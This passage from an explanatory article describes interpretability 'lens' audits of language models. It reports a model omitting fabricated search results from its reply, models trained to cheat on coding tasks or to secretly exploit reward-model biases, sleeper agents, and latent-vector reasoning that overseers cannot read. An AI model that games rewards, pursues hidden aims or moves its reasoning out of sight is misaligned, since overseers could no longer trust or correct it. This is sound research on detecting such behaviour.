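The lens can also find things that the model leaves out of its text, such as signs that its input was manipulated. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and didn't mention them in its reply, but the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading them.

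Gurnee and colleagues then tested two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks, partly through reinforcement learning in realistic coding environments, which makes it somewhat less artificial than a sleeper agent. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens, applied at the start of the model's replies, often showed words such as "fake" and "secretly". It almost never did so for a normal model. The other model had a hidden aim of exploiting biases in the system that rated its answers. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on simple arithmetic questions, and neither word appeared for the normal model.

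Unlike the sleeper-agent probe, this check worked on prompts that gave no sign of the problem. However, the researchers chose which words to count knowing what each model had learned, just as Rawat and colleagues knew which devil they were searching for. An auditor without that knowledge would have to pick out the suspicious words from lists that contain many ordinary ones.

### When there is no text to read

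Some experimental models reason by feeding an activation vector back into the model instead of choosing a token, and models can also send such vectors to each other. An inspector can then read only the final answer, or nothing if the receiving model acts without writing.

Choosing a token also discards information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each choice carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits. A small change to an activation often leaves the chosen token the same, so the change isn't passed on through the text. If the model feeds back the vector itself, the change can persist and affect every later step.

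Researchers could still test activations, but a probe or lens developed on models that write their reasoning might not work on vectors that never become words. A lens would also translate only the part of the vector that corresponds to words. For vectors sent between models over an error-free link, a digital signature would detect any change made in transit, as it does for other latent codes, but it would not detect a misleading vector from a backdoored sender.
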